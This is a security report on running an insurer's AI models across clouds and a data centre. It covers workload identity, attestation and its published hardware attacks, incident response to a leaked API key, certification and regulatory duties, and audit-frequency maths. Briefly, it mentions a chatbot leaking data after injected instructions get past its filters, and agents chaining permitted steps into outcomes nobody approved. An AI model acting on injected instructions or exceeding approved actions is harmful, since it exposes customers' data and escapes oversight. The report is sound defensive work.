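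CoSAI illustrates the problem using the example of a chatbot that exposes personal data after an attacker gets instructions past its filters. The model's developer is responsible for how easily the model follows such instructions, the cloud provider for keeping the damage within one customer's systems, and the application's developer for giving the chatbot access to the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and having a response plan. If nobody has settled these duties beforehand, the suppliers can blame each other while the leak continues.

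Not every provider publishes a division of duties for AI. CoSAI found none from AWS as of May 2026, so an AWS customer would have to work one out from contracts and general cloud documents. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished AI applications, which leave them the least to secure, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft sells such applications, but the advice suits a small firm with few security staff. The risks CoSAI lists for finished applications include a limited view of how the model behaves and dependence on one vendor.

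### How a program proves its identity in another cloud

Programs need credentials to call one another. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that machine identities outnumber human ones in large organisations by 80 to 1 or even 144 to 1. The gap suggests that people count them differently, but at either ratio there are too many to manage by hand.

The older method uses a stored key. An engineer creates a key in cloud B and copies it into cloud A, where the program presents it with every request. The key normally works for anyone who holds it, from any machine, until somebody revokes it. Atos recommends "vaulted credentials", which means keeping keys in a guarded store that controls and records who takes them out. A vault reduces careless copying, but a thief can still reuse a key that has left it.

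Workload identity avoids the stored key. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for it, and SPIRE is the standard's reference software. Suppose the insurer's training pipeline in cloud A has to deliver a finished model to cloud B:

1. A SPIRE agent on the pipeline's machine sends the insurer's SPIRE server a document, signed by cloud A, that identifies the machine and the account it belongs to. The server checks cloud A's signature.
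2. The pipeline asks the agent for an identity. The agent looks up facts about the running program, such as its container image and user account, and compares them with entries that the insurer registered in advance.
3. If they match, the server issues a signed token that names the program and the intended recipient and expires after perhaps five minutes.
4. The pipeline presents the token to cloud B. The insurer has already told cloud B to trust tokens from this server and has listed what each named program may do. Cloud B checks the signature, the expiry time, the recipient and the name.
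5. Cloud B returns temporary credentials that allow the pipeline to write to one folder for an hour. The pipeline uploads the model, and the credentials lapse.

Accepting another system's identities in this way is called federation. The data centre can run its own SPIRE server and exchange public keys with the one in the cloud, so that programs on each side can verify the identities of programs on the other. The data centre's server can then keep issuing identities to local programs when the connection to the cloud fails.

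The method doesn't stop a malicious package inside the pipeline, which runs as part of the pipeline and can therefore obtain a valid token. If cloud B checks which server issued a token but not which program the token names, every program with a token from that SPIRE server gets in. Removing a program from the server stops it from getting new tokens, but temporary credentials that cloud B has already issued may work until they expire. Anyone who steals the server's signing key can impersonate all the programs.

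AI agents choose their own sequence of actions, and Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent can take a series of steps, each within its permissions, whose combined effect nobody approved. Checking the agent's identity at every step would not reveal this. The insurer also can't use federation with a supplier that accepts only stored keys, so its gateway may still have to hold some keys.

### Turning one policy into several

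Suppose the insurer decides that claims may be handled only by approved models running on machines in Europe with logging turned on. No single control enforces all three rules across its clouds and its own hardware.

The insurer can use the same container platform and policy engine on its own servers and its rented GPUs. A policy engine is a program that accepts or refuses each request to start a container, and Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source example. The engineers write the rule about approved hashes once and load it in both places. They have to write the limit on regions separately for each cloud, in the language of that cloud's own policy system.

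A managed service usually gives customers no file to hash, so the rule there becomes a list of permitted model names and versions. For the commercial API, the gateway refuses requests for any model not on the list. These forms of the rule are weaker than the original, because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. The insurer should record this weakness next to the rule, because a dashboard showing four green lights would hide it.

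Controls can also differ in when they act. Some block a forbidden setting, while others let it take effect and report it afterwards. If a scan finds a publicly readable model store 15 minutes after it was exposed, somebody may already have copied the model.

One way to keep the translations consistent is to store them together under version control and give each one two tests, one making a request that the policy should allow and the other a request that it should refuse. Running both tests every day in every location would catch a translation that a provider's update had broken or an emergency exception that somebody forgot to remove.

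### Bringing the logs together

When the pipeline delivers a model, it may appear as a SPIRE identity in cloud A's records, a temporary session in cloud B's and a service account in the data centre's. A common format such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework gives these records shared fields for time, actor, action, object and result. A collector in each place translates the records into this format and sends them to one store.

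Even with shared field names, the insurer has to carry an identifier through the whole chain to show that the three actors are the same program. It could, for instance, put the SPIRE name into the name of cloud B's temporary session. Without that identifier, an investigator has to match the actors by time, which is unreliable when hundreds of jobs run at once.

Some information never reaches the collector. By default, AWS doesn't log reads of individual stored files, and Google Cloud leaves most of its data-access logs off. Customers often leave these logs off because of their volume and cost, but after a theft, investigators would need them to tell whether somebody copied the weights.

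Other information is lost when records are converted to the common format. A provider's record may contain a field that has no equivalent in that format, so a search of the standard fields misses it. If a provider renames a field, the collector may write a blank without reporting an error. The insurer should therefore keep the original records too. It should also have a harmless program read a decoy file in each location every day. If the record of that read doesn't appear in the central store within the expected time, the log path from that location is broken.

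A commercial API may provide only usage totals for each key, so any further detail has to come from the gateway's own log. That log won't include requests that a thief sends directly to the provider with a stolen key, but comparing the provider's total with the gateway's can reveal them. If the provider counts 12,000 requests in a day and the gateway sent 9,000, someone needs to explain the other 3,000.

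### What hardware attestation proves

When the insurer runs its model in cloud B, it normally has to trust the provider's administrators, who control the machines. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by running programs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose memory the hardware encrypts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the result as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it and the customer controls the data.

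AI models need this protection on the GPU as well as the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which Intel's technology protects a virtual machine (a software-defined computer within the physical one) and NVIDIA's extends that protection to the GPU. The hardware encrypts the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU, so prompts, answers and weights stay protected while the model runs.

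Attestation lets the insurer check the arrangement before sending anything secret. The main processor measures the software that the virtual machine loads at launch by hashing it, and signs the result. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, using an identity that NVIDIA built into the chip. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the processor's report, so that one signature covers both. A separate key service compares the measurements with expected values and releases the key to the encrypted disk only if they match; otherwise, the virtual machine does not start.

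The insurer could run that key service in its own data centre. Cloud B would store only encrypted weights, and a machine there would get the key only after passing the check.

None of this identifies the model. *PAL\*M* (2026) explains that an NVIDIA H100 GPU measures its own start-up code, firmware and confidential-computing mode. To identify the model, a program that the processor has already measured could compute the hash of the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the signed report. The insurer would then know that an approved file was loaded on a machine in the expected state, but not whether the file contained a backdoor when staff approved it.

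*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation mechanism depends on trust in the company's own keys and does not address where a machine physically is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the NVIDIA system, notes that the virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. An intruder who gets into the virtual machine through an ordinary software flaw is already inside the protected area. The same analysis calls NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders have had few ways to check it.

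### Attacks on confidential hardware

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that physical attacks on these systems had become cheap. They built a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and observes the encrypted traffic. It cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for an earlier set-up. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine and could then sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while running an AI application without hardware protection.

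The weakness is that when server processors encrypt memory, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix this on current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic, partly because Intel dropped an older design that resisted such attacks, and performance was one of its reasons.

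The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. In December 2025, however, AMD released updates against a different physical attack on its servers, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the company's threat model. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

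The makers' position is consistent, but customers often buy confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator, who has physical access. How much this matters depends on the host. A large cloud provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. An unknown firm that rents out GPUs cheaply may have none of these, and a forged report from its machines would look the same as a real one.

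Software attacks are harder to dismiss than physical ones. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan server chips, an older generation. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD systems and forge attestation reports. It works through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, so AMD can't declare it out of scope as it did the physical attacks. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that an attacker could corrupt a GPU's memory records and then take over the whole computer, although their attack was on GPUs in general, not specifically on confidential computing.

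Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only individual processors known to be in one. For the second option, the insurer could have cloud B list the machines it uses and refuse keys to all others. The insurer also has to keep the expected values in its key service up to date. After AMD's December 2025 updates, for example, a customer with affected servers could have raised the minimum firmware version. A machine that passed in November would then have failed in January, although an auditor would still have found that the insurer "uses confidential computing".

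### A leaked gateway key

The insurer's assistant uses a model called Claims-12, which engineers fine-tuned in cloud A. One copy of the model in cloud B handles ordinary claims, and another in the data centre handles medical files. A gateway in cloud B sends difficult claims to a commercial API, using a stored key called G. The test pipeline in cloud A also uses G, because the commercial model grades Claims-12's answers. A standby gateway in the data centre has a third copy of G.

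One morning, an outside researcher finds G in a public code repository. Somebody may have pasted it there by accident, or an intruder may have taken it from the gateway. A leaked key played a part in the 2026 attack on the gateway LiteLLM too. Until the logs rule out an intrusion, the insurer has to assume one:

1. **Commercial API: revoke G.** This stops the thief whichever copy leaked. Staff take over the difficult claims.
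2. **Cloud B: isolate the gateway.** Engineers save its disk and memory as evidence, disconnect it and list every other credential it held.
3. **All locations: revoke those credentials.** The gateway could call the model server in the data centre and read the model registry in cloud A. The insurer cancels both permissions and ends any open sessions, since they might outlast the credentials that started them.
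4. **All locations: find the other copies of G.** They include the test pipeline in cloud A and the standby gateway on site, and perhaps old backups and build logs. The copies no longer work, but any of them could be the source of the leak.
5. **All locations: check the logs.** At the commercial provider, staff look for requests that the gateway never sent and for stored files that G could open. In cloud A they look for changes to training data and models, in cloud B for new accounts or permissions, and on site for unusual queries about medical files.
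6. **Cloud B and data centre: check Claims-12.** Staff compare the hash of each running copy with the registry. If an intruder could also write to the registry, they compare it with a signed record kept offline.
7. **Cloud B and data centre: rebuild both gateways** from an approved image. If the leak came from the test pipeline, engineers rebuild its machines in cloud A as well. If no trustworthy copy of Claims-12 remains, they train it again from a verified data snapshot and repeat all the admission tests.
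8. **All locations: issue new keys and test.** The two gateways and the pipeline each get their own key with a spending limit. Staff confirm that G fails, run the baseline tests and return the difficult claims to the gateway.

Cloud B's team could revoke G and rebuild its gateway on its own, but without a shared inventory it might not know that cloud A's pipeline used the same key until the tests there began to fail. It could easily miss the standby gateway, which would come into service months later with old software and a revoked key. The hash comparison would also fail, because nobody could list every running copy of Claims-12 or say which hash was correct.

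The inventory therefore needs an entry for each key with its issuer, its owner, every program that holds it and everything it gives access to. The entry should identify the key by a fingerprint and never contain the key itself. AIBOMs don't normally cover keys, so the insurer has to add these entries and link them to its AIBOMs. It also has to keep a copy of the inventory where none of the gateway's credentials give access, or an intruder could delete the inventory that the response team needs.

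### A second cloud as a fallback

Protection against outages is the clearest reason to use a second provider. A cloud that is unavailable for 0.1% of the year is down for almost nine hours. If two such clouds failed independently, both would be down at the same time for about 30 seconds a year.

Failures are often not independent. If both clouds depend on one gateway that is down for four hours a year, the service is down for at least four hours a year. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines in clouds and offices, so a second cloud did not protect a company that had installed CrowdStrike's software in both. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion.

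Theft, by contrast, becomes more likely as more locations hold the model, because an attacker who wants a copy of Claims-12 needs to break into only one of them. As an invented example, suppose each location has a 2% chance per year of leaking a credential that opens the model store. With three independent locations, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 6%. A badly run data centre could still easily be riskier than two well-run clouds.

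Diversity can also make revocation easier. An insurer with one location has to choose between leaving a suspect system running and stopping all claims, and managers under pressure may wait too long. If a tested alternative is ready at a second location, they can shut down the suspect system straight away. This depends on keeping the two locations' credentials separate, so that an intruder in one can't follow the traffic to the other.

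A fallback also has to be kept up to date. The same open-weight model can behave differently at different hosts, so the insurer has to run its baseline tests on the fallback too. It should send some real claims through the fallback every few months, because expired certificates and missing permissions tend to show up only under real use. For a small firm that can settle claims by hand for two days, a written manual procedure may be a better fallback than a second cloud that nobody has time to maintain.

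Leaving a supplier for good takes more preparation. Some services let customers fine-tune a model but not download the result, so the insurer should keep the training data, settings and tests it would need to build a replacement elsewhere. The contract should state how much notice the supplier gives before withdrawing a model, how the insurer can export its logs and when the supplier deletes the insurer's data.

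On the last day, the insurer revokes the supplier's keys and removes the federation rules that let the supplier's programs in. These rules are easy to forget because they contain no password and never expire. If one remains, whoever later controls the old account may still be able to request access.

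## What certificates, standards and laws ask for after the first assessment

Most suppliers don't let every customer inspect their systems. The insurer's cloud providers and its model supplier are more likely to send a certificate or an auditor's report, and the insurer then has to judge how much of its own checking that document can replace. That depends on which systems and dates the assessors covered, and on laws that keep the customer responsible whatever certificates its suppliers hold.

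### What the common assessments certify

A penetration test report lists the attacks that worked during the test on the systems the owner opened to the testers. The report has no expiry date, so contracts and industry rules set when the owner must repeat the test. The security standard for payment cards, for example, calls for a test at least every 12 months and after any significant change.

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an American accounting standard for reports on companies that handle other organisations' data. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the company's management asserts that it has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, and a certified public accountant gives an opinion on both points. According to Wolters Kluwer (2022), a Type 1 report covers the controls as of a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to 12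 months, and also assesses whether the controls worked during that time.

Some audits already cover a period, but they check only a sample. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, an auditor picks some of the employees who left during the period and confirms that the company removed their access. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a guide from an audit firm, describes fieldwork on a sample of days. Suppose 300 people left a supplier during the year and six kept their access by mistake. An auditor who checked 25 of the 300 at random would miss all six about 59% of the time.

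A type 2 report also arrives late. One that covers January to June might reach the insurer in September, with no evidence about July or August. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from their own management that nothing important has changed.

The supplier also decides much of what the auditor tests. It writes the description of its system and chooses which topics to include besides security, such as availability or privacy. If a model host has no control for checking weights when they load, its SOC 2 report may list no problems and still contain nothing about tampered models.

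ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage a subject. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers AI. Certificates for both normally last three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a year and repeats the full assessment before the certificate expires.

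Neither certificate shows that a product is secure. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a model supplier must show an auditor that it has a process for assessing AI risks and managing its own suppliers, but it doesn't have to show that a particular version of its model is free of backdoors. A certificate may also cover only one office or service, yet look much like one that covers the whole company. For ISO/IEC 27001, the insurer can ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the supplier has adopted and gives reasons for leaving out the others.

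### How US federal practice moved towards monitoring

US government agencies once had to reauthorise each information system at least every three years. In 2011, Dempsey and colleagues' guide for NIST, SP 800-137, gave agencies a method for tracking their controls between reauthorisations. The White House budget office told agencies that same year that a working monitoring programme could replace the three-yearly reauthorisation. The office's standing policy, as quoted in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, defines such monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, threats, and incidents".

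FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies this policy to cloud services that agencies buy. In practice, its providers mostly ran monthly vulnerability scans. FedRAMP came to criticise this approach as little more than periodic scanning, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the rules that replaced it. The new rules cover two kinds of certification, the older Rev5 and the newer 20x, and grade services from Class A, a transitional class, to Class D, for the most sensitive uses.

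| Duty | How often | By machine or by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Verify machine-based resources, such as servers | Every 3 or 7 days for 20x Classes C and B; monthly for Rev5 | Automation recommended |
| Verify all other resources | Every 3 months | The rules leave the method open |
| Report on vulnerabilities | Monthly | A readable report is compulsory; a machine-readable feed is only recommended |
| Report on the service as a whole | Every 3 months | A readable report, plus structured data where FedRAMP has set a format |
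| Announce a major ("transformative") change | 30 and 10 business days before, then after completion and after validation | Written notice |
| Announce a lesser ("adaptive") change | Within 10 business days after it | Written notice |
| Report a security incident | Within 15 minutes to one business day, by severity and class | Initial, ongoing and final reports |

The quarterly report lists incidents, major changes and the vulnerabilities that the provider has accepted. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires agencies to read each report and decide whether the service still fits the risk they agreed to. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that agencies review the monthly vulnerability reports, and suggests looking only at the more serious vulnerabilities that are overdue or accepted. A vulnerability that will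 stay open for more than 192 days counts as accepted.

Providers previously had an hour to report any incident. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new incident rules give them 15 minutes for serious incidents in Class D services and a full business day for minor ones in the lowest classes. Providers no longer have to report incidents with only a "potential" effect on the confidentiality or integrity of government data.

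How much notice government customers get of a change depends on how their cloud provider classifies it. If the provider replaces the model behind a service and calls the change transformative, they get 30 business days' warning. If it calls the change adaptive, they may learn of it two weeks afterwards, and if it calls the change routine, it doesn't have to tell them. A customer with daily baseline tests like the insurer's could detect the new model before the notice arrives.

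Few of these duties bind existing providers yet, so it is too early to know whether the new regime prevents more breaches than the old one. The vulnerability rules become compulsory on 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026) will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow them by 7 March 2027. It had planned to start in June 2027 but brought the date forward after CISA issued a directive on patching. Quarterly reporting becomes compulsory for existing 20x services on 1 January 2027 and for existing Rev5 services on 2 April 2027, with a grace period for each. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

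### What NIST's AI documents ask for

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which Atos recommends in its four-phase plan, is voluntary and sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies and responsibilities. They should include rules for third-party software and data, and a plan for the failure of a high-risk supplier.
- **Map** means identifying a system's uses and risks, including those of each component that came from outside.
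- **Measure** means testing the system before release and regularly afterwards, and monitoring how it behaves in use.
- **Manage** means acting on the results. Organisations should monitor third-party resources regularly and include pre-trained models in routine maintenance.

The framework sets no intervals, and NIST issues no certificate for following it.

NIST has since begun adapting its general security documents to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems. Under that framework, organisations should assess each supplier's risks before signing a contract and monitor those risks for as long as the relationship lasts. In a separate project announced in August 2025, NIST is writing control overlays, which adapt selected controls from its security catalogue to particular uses such as AI assistants and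 agents. The catalogue already contains controls for reviewing suppliers and for continuous monitoring, but each organisation generally sets its own frequency.

NIST's framework leaves some numbers unspecified. FedRAMP set them for cloud services, but a private company has to choose its own. An organisation that re-tests its models once a year could therefore follow the framework as faithfully as one that re-tests weekly.

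### European duties that continue after release

The EU's AI Act puts most of its security duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is whoever develops such a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. If the insurer built a model to set prices for health or life insurance, that model would be high-risk and the insurer would be its provider.

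The provider must keep the system secure throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, so the duty extends to the supply chain. The quality-management rules on the Commission's *Article 17* page require tests before, during and after development. The provider must state how often it will run these tests, but it chooses the frequency.

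The provider has to collect data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this is meant to let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a continuous programme, though the requirement covers performance and legal compliance as well as security. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

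The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, changed the rules on suppliers. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption covers the maintainers of a free, open-source gateway program, even if the program holds many credentials.

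The omnibus also postponed the main high-risk rules, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out. The dates as of December 2026 are these:

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Oversight of technology suppliers in finance | 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring after release, incident reports | 2 August 2026, though with little effect yet |
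| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 15, 17 and 25 | Security, quality management and supplier agreements for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Remaining duties of manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 15, 17 and 25 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

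The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page accordingly lists 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that a provider would monitor its system against do not apply until December 2027. The two articles therefore seem to have almost no practical effect for now. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

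Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives providers an odd incentive to leave old systems unchanged, since doing so could keep them outside the Act. It is unclear whether a supplier's update to an underlying model would count as a significant design change.

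The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so the insurer could receive a warning and search its AIBOMs for the affected product.

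These reporting duties also cover older products. From December 2027, manufacturers must also check third-party components, keep an SBOM and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover models that customers reach only as an online service, or free software that nobody sells commercially. If a high-risk AI system does fall under the Act and meets its security requirements, under the omnibus it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

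The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already binds the insurer directly, because it covers most banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. The insurer has standing duties to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and to plan how it would leave the important ones. Contracts for critical functions must give the insurer and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier. The insurer must also test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year, and large firms must undergo a penetration test modelled on real attackers at least every three years.

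European regulators also supervise the biggest suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The designation gives regulators access that the insurer could not negotiate alone, but they look for risks to the whole financial system and will not check one customer's settings.

### The case for audits

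Outside auditors are more independent than the staff who run a monitoring programme. An engineer who approved a model has a reason to interpret an ambiguous alert as harmless, and a manager may set thresholds that avoid triggering alerts. The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which makes the auditor less independent, but professional rules and having their name on the report restrain auditors somewhat. Under the AI Act, most of the uses listed as high-risk, including health-insurance pricing, need only an internal assessment by the provider. When an outside body does approve a provider's quality management system, it keeps that system under surveillance afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page.

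Auditors can also investigate a problem further and question the design of a control. A tool can confirm that every release had two approvals, but a person has to ask whether one administrator gave both. A good penetration tester might combine a permission in one cloud with a forgotten server in another, although neither would raise an alarm alone.

Audits also help buyers compare suppliers, because auditors apply a common set of criteria, whereas each supplier's dashboard may measure different things. SOC 2 reports are only partly comparable, because suppliers write their own controls and two clean reports can cover quite different protections.

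Critics of automated compliance add that its checks measure settings, not security. A tool can verify that encryption is on, that logs are running and that no package has a known flaw, but a poisoned model would pass all of these checks. FedRAMP's own history supports this criticism. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) says that earlier FedRAMP guidance generally dealt only with the kinds of flaws found in public vulnerability lists. The companion rules on evaluation add that attackers are unlikely to be able to exploit most of the flaws that scanners find, so a provider could fix hundreds of them a month without becoming much safer.

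Defenders of continuous checking can reply that settings matter. If somebody makes a model store publicly readable in March, a check that runs every three days finds it within three days, while an auditor who comes in November may not find it until it has been exposed for eight months. The 2026 rules also define detection much more broadly than scanning, to include penetration tests, rewards for outside researchers who report flaws, threat intelligence and supply chain monitoring. They treat an out-of-date statement about a control as a vulnerability.

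This reply is only partly convincing. The binding intervals in those detection rules apply to checking the state of resources, the easiest part to automate. Penetration tests and supply chain monitoring have no set interval, so a provider under pressure might run the compulsory checks on time but rarely do the harder ones. The criticism also applies to many audits, since an auditor who samples 25 screenshots of settings is also measuring settings, and less often than a machine would.

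An organisation can use continuous management and one-time audits to check each other. FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed that outside assessors treat gaps in a provider's monitoring as high-impact findings. An auditor who works this way spends less time confirming settings that a tool already checks every few days, and more time checking whether the tool covers every system and whether anybody acts on its alerts.

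### What a supplier's certificate can do for its customer

A certificate can replace some of the insurer's own inspections. If a cloud provider's type 2 report covers the guards, locks and power supply at its data centres, the insurer has little reason to send its own inspectors there. The report is also evidence that the insurer chose its supplier with care. Under the AI Act, a system that conforms to an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a system this presumption.

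The certificate doesn't cover the customer's side of the work. SOC 2 reports usually list controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as removing their former employees' accounts. The insurer should assign each of these to a named person, as it does for the shared tasks in its clouds. LiteLLM, the gateway that was compromised, also advertised security certificates, but its customers were still responsible for revoking their own keys.

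Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it uses a supplier. A supplementary 2024 rule lets firms use suppliers' certificates and audit reports for critical functions, but not rely on them alone over time. The audit rights that the eight national agencies recommend therefore matter even if the insurer seldom uses them. Similarly, if the insurer builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model, the supplier's certificate can't replace monitoring after release, because the supplier doesn't see how the finished system treats the insurer's customers.

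American agencies are in much the same position. When a cloud service is FedRAMP-certified, an agency does not have to repeat the whole assessment, but it still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own data, and revisit that decision when the quarterly reports arrive. FedRAMP changed its term from "authorization" to "certification" to avoid confusion with the separate approval each agency must give before using a service.

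A certificate also might not cover the supplier's own suppliers. SOC 2 lets a company leave the firms it depends on out of its report. A model host that rents its processors from a large cloud provider could therefore present a clean report that excludes the machines the model runs on. The insurer would have to get the cloud provider's own report, then check that the two reports cover the same months and that each task excluded from one appears in the other.

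## What calculation and proof show about audits, signatures and hidden backdoors

An auditor who comes once a year will usually find a harmful change months after it arrived. A short calculation gives the average delay and how much an organisation can reduce it by checking more often. Other results, including mathematical proofs, concern harms that more frequent checking can't prevent.

### How long a harmful change stays hidden

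Suppose the insurer checks a system every T days, and somebody makes a harmful change at a random time. The change stays in place until a check finds it, and each check finds it with probability d, regardless of the results of earlier checks.

The first check comes between 0 and T days after the change, or T/2 days on average. If it misses, the insurer waits another T days for the next one. The average number of misses before a success is 1/d − 1, so:

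mean time to discovery = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If d is 0.8, the mean is three quarters of the interval, or about 274 days for yearly checks and 18 hours for daily ones.

| Chance that one check finds the change | Yearly checks | Quarterly checks | Weekly checks | Daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 183 days | 46 days | 3.5 days | 12 hours |
| 80% | 274 days | 68 days | 5.3 days | 18 hours |
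| 20% | 1,643 days | 411 days | 32 days | 4.5 days |

By this formula, a daily scan would match a yearly audit with d = 0.8 even if each scan had only a 1 in 274 chance of finding the change. That is hard to believe. The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the change, which is doubtful because a scanner that applies the same rules to the same file every night will give the same answer. Datadog, a security vendor, says in its article *dependency cooldowns* that scanners such as its own GuardDog detect malicious packages only if the scanners have rules for the particular signs an attacker leaves.

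Suppose instead that the scanner always finds the same 80% of harmful changes and always misses the other 20%, because it has no rule for them. The first scan still finds 80%. Independent scans would raise the total to 96% after the second scan and just over 99% after the third, but here it stays at 80% however often the scanner runs. The mean time to discovery is infinite because some changes are never found.

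A yearly audit that uses other methods makes a large difference here. If each audit has an 80% chance of finding a change the scanner can't see, the average time to detect a change is about 55 days, nearly all of it due to the fifth of changes that only the audit can find. Scanning four times a day would cut that average by about seven hours, while a second audit each year would cut it by 27 days.

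The formula is also too optimistic when some changes are merely harder to find than others. If half of all changes are certain to be found at a check and the other half have a 60% chance, the average chance is still 80%, but the mean time to detection with yearly checks rises to 304 days. An attacker who knows the audit calendar and makes a change just after an audit goes undetected for T/d days on average, which is 456 days for yearly audits with a uniform 80% chance of detection.

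The exposure window also includes the time staff take to contain a problem after a check finds it. If containment takes three days, the window for daily checks grows from 18 hours to almost four days, while the window for yearly checks barely changes. An organisation that slow to respond would gain more from a faster response than from hourly scans.

### Attacks that are over before the next check

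The calculation assumes that the harmful change is still there when the next check runs. Malicious software packages often disappear sooner. By one estimate, the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 was available for 104 minutes. A scan at a fixed time each day has about a 7% chance of falling within that period (104 of 1,440 minutes). LiteLLM's *Security Update* puts the period at about 40 minutes, which lowers the chance to under 3%.

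A later scan of the insurer's own machines could still find the installed package, but only after the theft. PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, explains in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. Deleting the package doesn't stop the attackers from using the stolen credentials, so the insurer has to revoke every credential the malware could have read.

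Removing a package at its source doesn't always stop new installations either. The Go programming language has a public proxy that stores copies of packages, called modules, so that old builds keep working. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found malicious modules still available there after their original repositories were gone. The study confirmed 2,289 malicious module versions, and the Go team acted on 1,377 of them as a result.

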